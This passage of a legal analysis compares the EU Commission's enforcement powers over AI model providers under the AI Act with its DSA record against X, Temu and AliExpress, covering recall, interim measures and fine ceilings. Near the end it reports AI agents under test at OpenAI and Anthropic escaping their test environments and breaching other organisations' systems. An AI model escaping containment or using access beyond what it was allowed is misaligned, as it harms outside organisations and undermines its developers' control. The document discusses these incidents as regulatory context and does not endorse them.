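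The General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the fees that Meta and TikTok paid for supervision in 2023, because the Commission had set out the method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The companies gained little at first. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that they still owed a fee, so the General Court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to replace them.

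The Commission's most serious defeat came under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of large technology companies. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's designation for its Marketplace service but upheld it for Messenger, according to SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026). The judges are evidently willing to overrule the Commission on a designation, so automatic deference cannot explain the Commission's record under the DSA.

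The Zalando ruling could help the Commission in a dispute over how much computing power a company used to train a model. If the company had kept no usable records, it would struggle to challenge a reasonable estimate that put the model above the threshold of 10^25 operations. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, an option Zalando did not have.

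The designation rulings are a much poorer guide to a case about whether a company did enough to reduce a risk. The judges in the Zalando case had to decide which users to count. In a case over Article 55 of the AI Act, judges might have to decide whether a laboratory's tests were "state of the art" when it ran them, with experts on both sides and no agreed numerical standard.

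## Orders to change, restrict, withdraw or recall

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to change a model, limit who can use it or take it off the market without opening formal proceedings. Under the DSA, the Commission can make a platform fix a breach, but it has to open formal proceedings first, and it needs a national court to block the whole service.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any request under Article 93, so the evidence on how companies respond to such orders comes from the DSA.

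### What the Commission can ask for

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- under point (a), steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as publishing a missing summary of training content or appointing a representative in the EU
- under point (b), steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
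- under point (c), restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

The Act does not define a "serious and substantiated" concern. Suppose the AI Office finds that a model can complete 64 of 100 dangerous tasks, when its provider had reported 40. The Office would have to explain why a score of 64 is a serious concern, beyond showing that the provider's figure was wrong. It would not have to wait for an attack, because the definition of systemic risk, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

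Point (c) has no such condition. As written, the Commission needs more evidence to request a better safety filter than to request the model's withdrawal. EU law limits this problem by requiring every measure to be proportionate. A court would ask why a milder request would not have been enough, and the Commission would struggle to answer if it had never tested the model.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must therefore give its reasons and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow the provider at least ten working days to comment. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult the AI Board.

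The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the AI Office to notify a country's authority before it withdraws an AI system from that country's market. The Act has no such rule for models, so a government whose ministries rely on a model could learn of its withdrawal at the same time as everyone else.

### Can a provider refuse a "request"?

A "request" under Article 93 is binding in effect, because a provider that refuses it risks a fine under Article 101. The Act's preamble, in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, also describes requests for measures as a way to make the duties "enforceable". The Act uses the same word for access to a model under Article 92, and the European Commission states in its summary of that article that providers must comply or face fines.

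The form a request must take is less clear. The Procedural Regulation requires a formal decision, with a deadline and technical details, when the Commission wants access to a model, but it has no equivalent rule for measures under Article 93. A company can challenge a decision in the General Court within two months, but one that received an informal letter might not know whether to sue at once or wait for a fine. EU judges look at an act's legal effects, not its title, so they would probably hear a challenge to a request that exposes the company to a fine. The Commission could remove the doubt by adopting every request as a decision.

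If a provider refuses to comply, a binding request does not by itself take its model offline. The Commission would have to complete formal proceedings before it could fine the provider, and Article 93 does not let it order internet companies to block the model in the meantime.

The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems such as ChatGPT than over the models they run on. The Digital Omnibus gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including the power to withdraw or recall a system by decision. Such an authority can also require online services to restrict access to a website if nothing else would remove a serious risk.

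### The missing Article 55

Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, including cybersecurity. If a provider keeps the weights of a powerful model on a badly protected server, the Commission cannot use point (a) to request better security. It could use point (b) if an evaluation had already raised serious concern about a systemic risk, or point (c) to restrict the model. It could also open a case and fine the provider, because Article 101 covers breaches of Article 55.

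The omission could be a drafting mistake, since the preamble presents requests as a way to enforce model providers' duties in general. But Articles 53 and 54 form one section of the Act and Article 55, on systemic risk, forms the next, which suggests that lawmakers left out the systemic-risk section on purpose. They may have wanted the Commission to gather evidence before it told a provider how to make its model safe.

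That reasoning makes sense for safeguards, where experts can disagree about what works, but it makes little sense for a late incident report, since the Commission can easily establish that a report is late. As the text stands, the Commission could ask for the facts of the incident under Article 91 and threaten a fine, but it could not use point (a) to make the provider set up a proper reporting process.

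### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. For a model, the closest equivalents depend on how people access it.

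| How people get the model | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the provider's computers | Approved customers only, or no dangerous features | No new users in the EU | Cut off existing users |
| Inside other companies' products | Low-risk products only | No new business customers | Cut off existing products and delete licensed copies |
| As downloadable weights | Vetted researchers only | Remove the download | Ask people to delete their copies |

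A provider that runs a model on its own computers can carry out all three measures quickly. Withdrawal and recall are hard to tell apart in this case, because the provider supplies the model again each time someone uses it. A request to "withdraw" the model could mean closing it to new customers or to everyone, so the Commission would have to specify which it wants.

Switching off a hosted model in the EU would protect Europeans from only some of its risks. The model could no longer manipulate users in France, but a criminal outside the EU could still use it to break into a French hospital's network. The provider could also keep running the model internally, where it might escape from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July. For these risks, the Commission would do better to request mitigation under point (b), such as stronger test environments or worldwide limits on what the model will do.

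An order to withdraw or recall a model also harms companies that have built it into their products. If a provider cut off the travel agency from the earlier example, the agency's booking assistant would stop working the same day. Article 94 gives procedural rights to the model's provider but not to the agency, which may have done nothing wrong. The Commission could give companies a month to switch to another model, but the danger would continue for that month. A restriction might be better, since a model that helps people attack computer networks could perhaps still book hotels if the provider blocked everything else.

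Some companies run a licensed copy of a model on their own servers. The provider would have to rely on its contracts with these companies to recall the model, because Article 93 does not let the Commission give orders to companies that merely use it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that has retrained a model extensively may count as the provider of a new model. The Commission would then need to send that company a separate request.

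### Where recall cannot work

Recall fails almost completely once people have downloaded a model's weights. A downloaded copy works without any connection to the provider, so the provider cannot switch it off or find out where it is. If 100,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it when the provider asks, 1,000 people still have copies, and any of them could put the file back online.

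Restriction and withdrawal come too late for the same reason. Removing the official download would still make the model harder for casual users to find, and hosting sites might agree to delete other copies, but this would do little to stop a determined criminal. Mitigation has similar limits, because a provider can release a safer version but cannot make anyone use it. The remaining options are measures outside the model, such as fixing the software flaws it is good at exploiting.

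A provider could legally comply with a recall request even if copies of the model remained usable. If the definition of recall for AI systems also applies to models, a recall must aim to disable them but does not have to succeed. The provider could publish a warning, end the licence and ask websites to remove the file.

Lawmakers accepted a similar limit in July 2026 when they banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Under the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, providers must take corrective measures when users get around the safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable for the system and how the provider released it, "such as open-source releases". The passage does not concern general-purpose models, but a provider could cite it to argue that recalling an open model is not an "appropriate" measure.

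The argument is sound in that an impossible order achieves nothing, but accepting it would also reward a company for releasing a model in a way it cannot undo. If a recall cannot work, the Commission has more reason to examine an open model before its release.

### Interim measures against a model

Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation seems to let the European Commission stop a release in time. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

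Suppose a company is about to publish a new model's weights, and the AI Office has evidence that the company never tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commission could order the company to delay the release while the Commission investigates.

The company could reply that the Act gives the Commission no such power. Article 93 does not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the Procedural Regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that can lead to a fine. An order to hold back a model is not an evaluation, and Article 5(3) applies "before opening proceedings", so the order is not part of those proceedings either. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add powers to it. Lawmakers also wrote interim measures into the DSA two years before they passed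 the AI Act, so they could easily have included them in the AI Act.

The Commission's best precedent for interim measures is *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them, although the regulation in force did not mention them, because it needed them to do its job. The Commission could argue by analogy that its power to request a model's withdrawal would be worthless if a company could publish the weights first. In *Ford* (1984), however, the Court ruled that an interim measure must stay within what the final decision could order. Proceedings to fine a model provider can end only in a fine or in the closure of the case, so an order to hold back a model would have to rest on Article 93.

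PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that the draft already contained the power, so the Commission must have considered the point. The regulation's preamble explains most of its other rules but gives no reason for this one.

The legal basis therefore looks weak, and the Commission would be safer making an urgent request under Article 93(1)(c) to restrict the model. Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation already allows it to act without a prior hearing when health or safety requires urgent action. The Commission could cite both provisions in one decision. Using Article 93 would also help if the company disobeyed, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

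A company could object to either route, as it could to testing under Article 92, by arguing that the Act does not cover a model before its release. The argument is weaker here, because a company that has announced a release date can hardly claim that it is only doing research.

### The threat against TikTok Lite

Article 70 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, explicitly allows the Commission to order interim measures, but only after it has opened a case and only to prevent serious damage to the service's own users. The order must have a time limit, but the Commission can renew it. Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation protects the wider public and sets no time limit. But the DSA is stricter with companies that disobey, because ignoring an interim measure is itself a ground for a non-compliance decision, according to the text from Prighter.

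The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026, contains no interim measures. The Commission came closest to imposing them in April 2024, when TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app's rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following accounts and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the programme would be addictive, especially for minors, and TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch.

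On 22 April the Commission opened a case and said it intended to suspend the programme. It saw a risk of serious damage to users' mental health and gave TikTok two days to respond, as SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite* explains. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, demanded "compelling proof of its safety", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024).

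TikTok suspended the TikTok Lite Rewards programme on 24 April 2024. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The commitment ended the case after 105 days (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

The threat worked so quickly that the Commission never had to impose the suspension or defend it in court. But TikTok gave up very little, since the programme was only weeks old, operated in two EU countries and was separate from the main app. The Commission could also easily show that the risk assessment was missing. TikTok would probably have fought much harder to keep its recommendation feed.

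### Binding commitments

Under Article 71 of the DSA, a company can offer commitments on any duty at issue in a case, and the Commission can make them binding instead of continuing the case. A company that breaks a binding commitment breaches the DSA. The Commission can also reopen the case if the facts change materially or the company supplied false information.

Commitments under Article 93(3) of the AI Act are narrower. Only providers of models with systemic risk can make them, only during a structured dialogue, and only for measures that reduce such a risk. For example, a provider could make a binding promise to improve its safety filter, but not to publish a missing training summary.

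The AI Act is more flexible in one respect, because the Commission can accept commitments without opening a case. The Act is less clear about what happens if the provider breaks them. The Commission can reopen a closed case, but the Act does not expressly make breaking a commitment an infringement. If there was no case to reopen, the Commission could request the promised measure under Article 93(1) and fine the provider for ignoring the request.

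The Commission accepted commitments in two more DSA cases in 2025. In June, AliExpress settled several concerns, including the transparency of its advertising and recommender systems, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. A monitoring trustee checks whether the company keeps its commitments. On the same day, the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had done too little about illegal products. It fined the company more than a year later. A company can therefore settle the easier parts of a case and still face a penalty for the rest.

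On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok on its public archive of advertisements. The same day it fined X, partly over X's archive. By making commitments, TikTok avoided a fine over its archive, but other parts of the case against it continued.

### Orders and action plans

If the Commission and a platform do not settle, the case can end in a non-compliance decision. Under Article 73 of the DSA, the Commission must then set a reasonable period for the company to comply. The company usually proposes how it will comply, and for breaches of the extra duties it does so in an action plan under Article 75.

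Temu submitted the next plan after X's. In May 2026, the Commission decided that the shopping platform had failed to assess its risks properly, and it gave Temu until 28 August to submit a plan (European Commission, 2026). The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October.

The plan contains five measures against illegal products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu must:

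- analyse the risks of its own platform
- use reliable metrics to check whether its measures reduce those risks
- assess the limits of its content moderation
- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods
- examine how sellers manipulate its features to promote them

Temu has four months to produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, so the Commission should receive it by late February 2027.

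Most of these measures require Temu to study illegal products, and none directly requires it to sell fewer, because the breach concerned a poor risk assessment. A better assessment could lead to better safeguards, since Temu would find it harder to justify ignoring a problem it had measured itself. But shoppers may not notice any difference for a while. The decision also settled only one of four parts of the investigation (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The parts on addictive design, recommender systems and researchers' access to data remained open.

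### Blocking a platform as a last resort

The Commission cannot block a platform by itself, but under Article 82 of the DSA it can ask the Digital Services Coordinator in the company's home country to start the procedure in Article 51(3). It can do this only if it has used all its other powers without success and the breach is still causing serious harm.

The coordinator first requires the company's management to adopt a plan to end the breach. The coordinator can ask a court to restrict access to the service temporarily only if that fails and the breach involves a criminal offence that threatens people's life or safety. A bad advertising archive, for example, could not lead to a block. An order lasts four weeks, and the coordinator can extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a limit set by the court.

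An Irish court would hear most such cases, because Ireland is the home country of 17 of the 28 designated services, including ChatGPT, TikTok and X. The Law Reform Commission's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024) shows that Ireland has passed rules on "access blocking orders" for this purpose. The European Commission can submit written observations to the court, and the judges cannot contradict a decision it has already taken under the DSA (Prighter text). The European Commission's list includes no request for a block.

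### Which law reaches further

As written, the AI Act gives the Commission more power over a single product than the DSA does. The Commission can ask a company to withdraw an entire model without going to court, exhausting its other powers or proving a crime. The DSA covers a wider range of problems and is better suited to a company that resists. Under it, the Commission can order a platform to remedy a breach of any of its duties and add daily penalties if the platform ignores an order or breaks a commitment.

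All the visible changes so far have come from the DSA. Comparing the two laws is unfair to the AI Act because its enforcement powers are only four months old, and an AI company might quietly change a model to avoid a request. The changes under the DSA have also been fairly modest. The clearest case of a product being withdrawn is TikTok Lite's rewards programme, while the action plans accepted from X and Temu mainly concern transparency and risk assessment.

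It is hard to predict whether a threat would work as quickly against an AI laboratory as it did against TikTok. A leading model can bring in much of a laboratory's revenue, which gives the laboratory a strong reason to go to court. But a laboratory that hosts its models can often move customers back to the previous version within hours. If that version is safe enough, the laboratory might rather return to it temporarily than fight in public over whether its newest model is dangerous.

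## Fines: the 3 and 6 percent ceilings and the amounts imposed

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% for most model providers under the AI Act. So far it has fined three platforms and no model providers. The fines on Temu and AliExpress were each less than half a percent of the parent company's turnover, well below the AI Act's ceiling as well.

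### The ceilings in figures

If T is a company's worldwide turnover in the financial year before the decision, the maximum fines are:

- AI Act, model providers (Article 101): max(0.03T, €15 million), meaning the higher of the two amounts
- DSA, breaches of its duties (Article 74): 0.06T
- DSA, failures over information (Article 74): 0.01T

The 6% ceiling also covers companies that ignore interim measures or break binding commitments, according to EDAA's *Enforcement and Penalties under the EU Digital Services Act*. The 1% ceiling covers failures such as giving false answers or refusing an inspection.

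| Worldwide turnover | AI Act | DSA | DSA, information failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €6 million | €1 million |
| €250 million | €15 million | €15 million | €2.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €30 million | €5 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €600 million | €100 million |
| €120 billion | €3.6 billion | €7.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The AI Act's ceiling is higher than the DSA's for companies with a turnover below €250 million. At €500 million and above, the DSA's ceiling is twice the AI Act's.

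The first row could represent a small European developer. The last row is the turnover of Alibaba, the Chinese group that owns AliExpress, as reported by Eunews (2026). Alibaba also develops the Qwen AI models, so it could in principle face both ceilings. For OpenAI or Anthropic, every €10 billion of turnover adds €300 million to the maximum fine under the AI Act and would add €600 million under the DSA, although Anthropic has no designated service.

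The choice of year matters for companies that grow this fast. If a laboratory's turnover rose from €10 billion in 2025 to €30 billion in 2026, the Commission could triple the maximum AI Act fine, from €300 million to €900 million, by imposing it in January 2027 instead of December 2026.

The ceiling is much higher relative to turnover for small developers. The €15 million is 15% of turnover for a company with €100 million, and 75% for one with €20 million. Article 99, which sets the fines for most other breaches of the AI Act, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep every fine proportionate, so it would struggle to defend one that took most of a start-up's annual turnover.

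Lawmakers gave no reason for the 3% ceiling in the Act's preamble, which only calls for fines at an appropriate level. They may have wanted consistency, because Article 99 sets the same ceilings of 3% and €15 million for most breaches by companies that make high-risk AI systems. That parallel is debatable, since a frontier model with poor security could do far more damage than a recruitment tool with inadequate documentation.

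### What the Commission has to prove and consider

Under both laws, the Commission can fine a company for breaking its duties only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. X argued that it had acted neither intentionally nor negligently, because the DSA was new and vague and no court had interpreted it. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that a large company with access to legal advice has to work out its duties from the day they apply. It added that X had almost two decades of experience giving researchers access to data.

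An AI laboratory could use X's argument against the duty to run "state-of-the-art" tests, and its case would be somewhat stronger than X's because experts disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. The argument would not help a laboratory that reported an incident months late.

Article 101 of the AI Act sets a single 3% ceiling for all the misconduct it covers, from breaching the Act's duties to refusing access to a model. A laboratory therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing access. Under the DSA, a platform that expects an inspection to reveal a serious breach has an incentive to refuse the inspectors, because it risks a fine of up to 1% for refusing and up to 6% for the breach. The DSA offsets this incentive with daily penalties, which make a long refusal expensive.

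Both laws require the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine. Under the DSA it must also consider whether the company has broken the law before, while under the AI Act it must also consider any commitments the provider made to the AI Office or in a code of practice.

Article 101 of the AI Act does not specify whether commitments made under the code of practice should raise or lower a fine. A company that signed the code and mostly followed it could reasonably ask for a reduction, while one that signed and ignored its promises might deserve a higher fine because it falsely reassured the AI Office. Meta refused to sign, so it cannot ask for credit as a signatory, but the Commission should not punish it for that refusal because the code is voluntary.

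### Whose turnover counts

If a laboratory with a turnover of €1 billion belongs to a group with €100 billion, 3% is either €30 million or €3 billion.

The DSA uses the definition of turnover in EU merger law, which adds together the turnover of the companies in a group. X argued that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover counted, because the European Commission had addressed the designation to that company. The Commission counted the turnover of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk". It made Musk and three of his companies jointly liable, so it can collect the entire fine from any of them.

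The Commission never learned the turnover of this unit. X supplied a figure only for X Holdings, and the published decision omits it. But the Commission concluded that the three fines together did not exceed 6% of X Holdings' turnover, so the legality of the fines did not depend on the dispute about Musk's other businesses.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and not based on the revenues of Musk's wider businesses. This is broadly consistent with the decision, in which the Commission used those businesses to define the ceiling and to argue that the fine had to be large enough to deter, but did not calculate the fine as a percentage of their revenue.

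In its court challenge to this approach, X.AI Holdings also argues that the Commission failed to show that Musk and the three companies formed a single unit, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Winning on this point could free some of the four from liability. The argument would help less in disputing the ceiling, given how the fines compare with X Holdings' own turnover.

The AI Act is less clear than the DSA about whose turnover counts, because Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" without defining it. The Commission could argue for counting the whole group's turnover by citing *ILVA* (2025), in which the Court of Justice used the competition-law concept of an "undertaking" to set the ceiling for data protection fines. A provider could respond that only its own turnover counts, because the data protection law's preamble mentions that concept and Article 101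 does not. The difference would matter most for a laboratory inside a large group, such as Google DeepMind, and much less for OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn most of their money from their own models.

### The missing daily penalty

Article 76 of the DSA, as reproduced by Prighter, allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for late answers and ignored orders.

A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion takes in about €27.4 million a day, so it would owe up to €1.37 million in penalties for each day. At that rate, the penalties would reach its maximum DSA fine of €600 million after 438 days. The total grows slowly, but the company knows that each further day adds to it.

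The Commission warned X that it would impose daily penalties if the company missed the deadlines for fixing the checkmark or submitting an action plan. It did not set the daily amount in advance. The Commission gave Temu and AliExpress similar warnings when it fined them. Its list of enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026, shows no daily penalties against any platform.

Article 101 of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but it gives the Commission the power to impose only fines. It sets no daily rate, no starting date and no list of failures that could lead to a daily penalty. The reference to periodic penalty payments is probably left over from an earlier draft or another law. The next sentence of the same paragraph also omits the word "take", so it requires the Commission to "also into account"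 a provider's commitments.

The Commission almost certainly cannot charge model providers daily penalties on this basis. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, which a passing mention does not provide. The Procedural Regulation could not create a new penalty either, and the preamble the Commission published refers only to fines.

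If the Commission requests access to a model by 1 March and the provider refuses, the Commission can open a case, send preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days for the reply and impose a fine. It could mention the length of the refusal in that fine, but could not increase the fine for each further day. To take continued refusal into account, it would have to start again, probably with a new request and a second case.

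When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they let the AI Office impose daily penalties in cases about AI systems but did not fix the stray words about models in Article 101. The Office could therefore impose daily penalties on OpenAI in a case about ChatGPT as a product, but not in one about the model behind it.

### The three DSA fines

The European Commission's list shows no DSA fines after the July 2026 fine on AliExpress. The table compares each fine with the parent group's turnover and the service's monthly EU users, as the Commission listed them in November 2026.

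| Company | Fine | Breach | Share of group turnover | Fine per EU user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | Checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | Not public | €1.04 |
| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | Risk assessment | About 0.4% | €2.67 |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | Risk assessment and mitigation | About 0.5% | €5.27 |

#### X

The Commission's reasoning is easiest to follow in the X case, because the full decision is public, with some redactions. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, says that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026. The Commission published it in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

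The Commission imposed fines of €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers. It considered the checkmark "particularly serious" because it broke an express ban and directly deceived users. The other two breaches were "at least serious". They harmed users only indirectly, by making it harder for others to study the platform.

Several factors counted towards a higher fine. X had about 109 million monthly users in the EU, more than twice the threshold for designation. It could have profited from the breaches, for example by selling checkmarks and charging researchers for data that should have been free. All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission classed as a medium duration. The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and treated the DSA's newness as a reason to reduce the fine.

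The European Commission did not show how these factors led to €45 million. It gave no starting amount and no percentages. Its published guidelines for competition cases start from a share of the sales affected, so a company in a price-fixing cartel can roughly estimate its fine, but there are no such guidelines for the DSA. The Commission argued that without them it only has to name the factors it considered. X objected that the assessment lacked "context and quantification", and X.AI Holdings has told the court that the Commission did not give sufficient reasons for the fine.

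The objection is a fair criticism of the method, even if it fails in court. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much it reduced X's fine because the law was new, or how large the fine for the same conduct would be in 2028. But a company that could calculate its fine exactly might decide that breaking the rules was worth the money.

#### Temu

Temu's fine concerned its 2024 risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child.

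The Commission based Temu's €200 million fine on the breach's nature, its duration and the number of users affected. It called the failure to carry out a proper assessment "particularly serious" because the DSA's other safeguards depend on that assessment. Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, reported revenue of $55 billion for 2025, according to The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys*. The 6 percent ceiling would therefore have been about $3.3 billion, roughly 14 times the fine.

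Temu called the fine disproportionate in a statement, according to Insurance Journal's *Temu Fined €200 Million by EU Over Dangerous Toys, Chargers* (2026). The law firm Loyens & Loeff reported that the company was considering an appeal.

#### AliExpress

The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) found that AliExpress had failed both to assess the risk of illegal products and to reduce it. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* adds that the company had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products.

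*AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) describes what went wrong at AliExpress. Counterfeit clothes and unsafe toys stayed online for weeks after someone flagged them. The recommendation system promoted illegal products before moderators removed them. AliExpress had a policy for punishing dishonest sellers but did not enforce it. Sellers also avoided stricter checks by listing products in the wrong category.

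The Commission again reduced the fine because the DSA was relatively new, according to Eunews. AliExpress complained that the fine was disproportionate and did not reflect the improvements it had made (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). The company told DW that it planned to appeal.

This is the most relevant of the three cases for AI laboratories, because it is the first in which the Commission fined a platform for doing too little to reduce a systemic risk, and Article 55 of the AI Act contains a similar duty. But the Commission had unusually good evidence, because anyone could see the illegal products on the site. It would be much harder to prove that a laboratory had done too little to prevent a cyberattack that has not happened yet.

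#### What seems to determine the amount

The fine per user was five times as high for AliExpress as for X, so the number of users cannot explain the amounts. Company size probably explains more. AliExpress's fine was almost three times Temu's, and Alibaba's turnover is about two and a half times PDD's, so the two fines are nearly the same share of turnover. AliExpress also broke one more duty than Temu, which should have raised its share noticeably if the Commission used a fixed formula. But two fines are too few to establish a rate, and the similarity could be a coincidence.

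### Fines under both laws

OpenAI could face fines under both the DSA and the AI Act for different breaches. For each €10 billion of turnover, the maximum is €600 million under the DSA and €300 million for breaches of its duties as a model provider under the AI Act. If ChatGPT also involved a practice that the AI Act bans, Article 99 would allow a further fine of up to 7%, or €700 million. Together, the three maximum fines come to €1.6 billion, or 16% of turnover. The DSA fines will become much more relevant around the new year, when the extra duties for ChatGPT take effect.

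In the X case, the European Commission took the view that the 6% ceiling applies to each infringement separately, which would have allowed fines of up to 18% of turnover for X's three breaches. If the Commission read Article 101 in the same way, a provider that had no copyright policy, reported an incident late and refused access to its model could face fines of up to 9% of turnover. A court would still require the total to be proportionate, and no model provider has had the chance to contest this reading.

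A single event could breach both laws. If ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to self-harm and the Commission fined OpenAI under both, OpenAI could object that it was being punished twice for the same conduct, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings over the same facts if the laws pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate and the combined penalty is not excessive. The Commission would probably meet the first condition, because the DSA concerns how a service affects its users and Article 55 concerns how a provider tests and controls its model. It would have to take the first fine into account when setting the second.

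### Does the lower ceiling matter?

The fines so far suggest that the difference between the 3% and 6% ceilings hardly matters. The fines on Temu and AliExpress would have had to be six or seven times as high to reach 3% of turnover. X's percentage is not public, but its total fine of €120 million was no more than 6% of X Holdings' turnover. That turnover must therefore have been at least €2 billion, and the largest of X's three fines, €45 million, was at most 2.25% of it. If the ceiling applies to each infringement separately, the Commission could have imposed all its DSA fines under a 3% ceiling.

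A lower ceiling could still lead to lower fines if officials think of a fine as a fraction of the maximum. Temu's fine was about 7% of the maximum, and the same fraction of a 3% ceiling would be half as much money. The X decision gives little support for this theory, because the Commission set the amounts first and then checked them against the ceiling. But the Commission explained so little about how it chose the amounts that nobody can rule the theory out.

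The ceiling would matter more if the Commission faced a worse case than those it has decided so far. It has not yet found a repeat offender, and it reduced at least two of the three fines because the law was new. It may well be as lenient when it sets the first AI Act fines. Later, a laboratory might deliberately skip safety tests to release a model three months before its competitors. If that lead were worth €1 billion, a maximum fine of €300 million would not deter the laboratory.

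Fines may also matter less to companies than other consequences. Fabbri argues that large platforms probably worry more about exposing how they work than about paying relatively small fines. For a laboratory, having to withdraw a model could be worse than either. Suppose a laboratory with a turnover of €10 billion earns €1 billion a year from its newest model in the EU, or about €2.74 million a day. If it withdrew the model, the lost revenue would equal a fine at Temu's rate, €40 million, after about 15 days and the AI Act's maximum fine after about 110 days. The loss would be smaller if customers accepted an older model instead.

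The ceiling still matters despite this comparison, because the Commission relies on fines to make a provider obey the withdrawal request. If the laboratory ignored the request, it would keep earning €2.74 million a day from the model in the EU and would face no daily penalty. After about 110 days, it would have earned more than the maximum fine for disobeying. Even if the DSA's daily penalty applied, it would be €1.37 million, only half of the model's daily EU revenue.

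Open defiance is still unlikely. Running a large model is expensive, so a fine would take a larger share of the laboratory's profit than of its revenue. The Commission could impose further fines if the laboratory kept refusing, and banks and hospitals might stop buying from a supplier that was openly breaking EU law. The AI Office could also order the laboratory to withdraw its own chatbot, which counts as an AI system, with daily penalties if it refused. A higher ceiling on fines would help most against a laboratory that sells its model only to other businesses, because it has no such product to lose.

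## The first use of the AI Act powers, on OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its AI Act powers in August 2026, and by December it was considering formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, AI agents under test at both companies had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission has sent both companies requests for information and is assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about how much further it can go, because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model's release.

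### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models during an internal evaluation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

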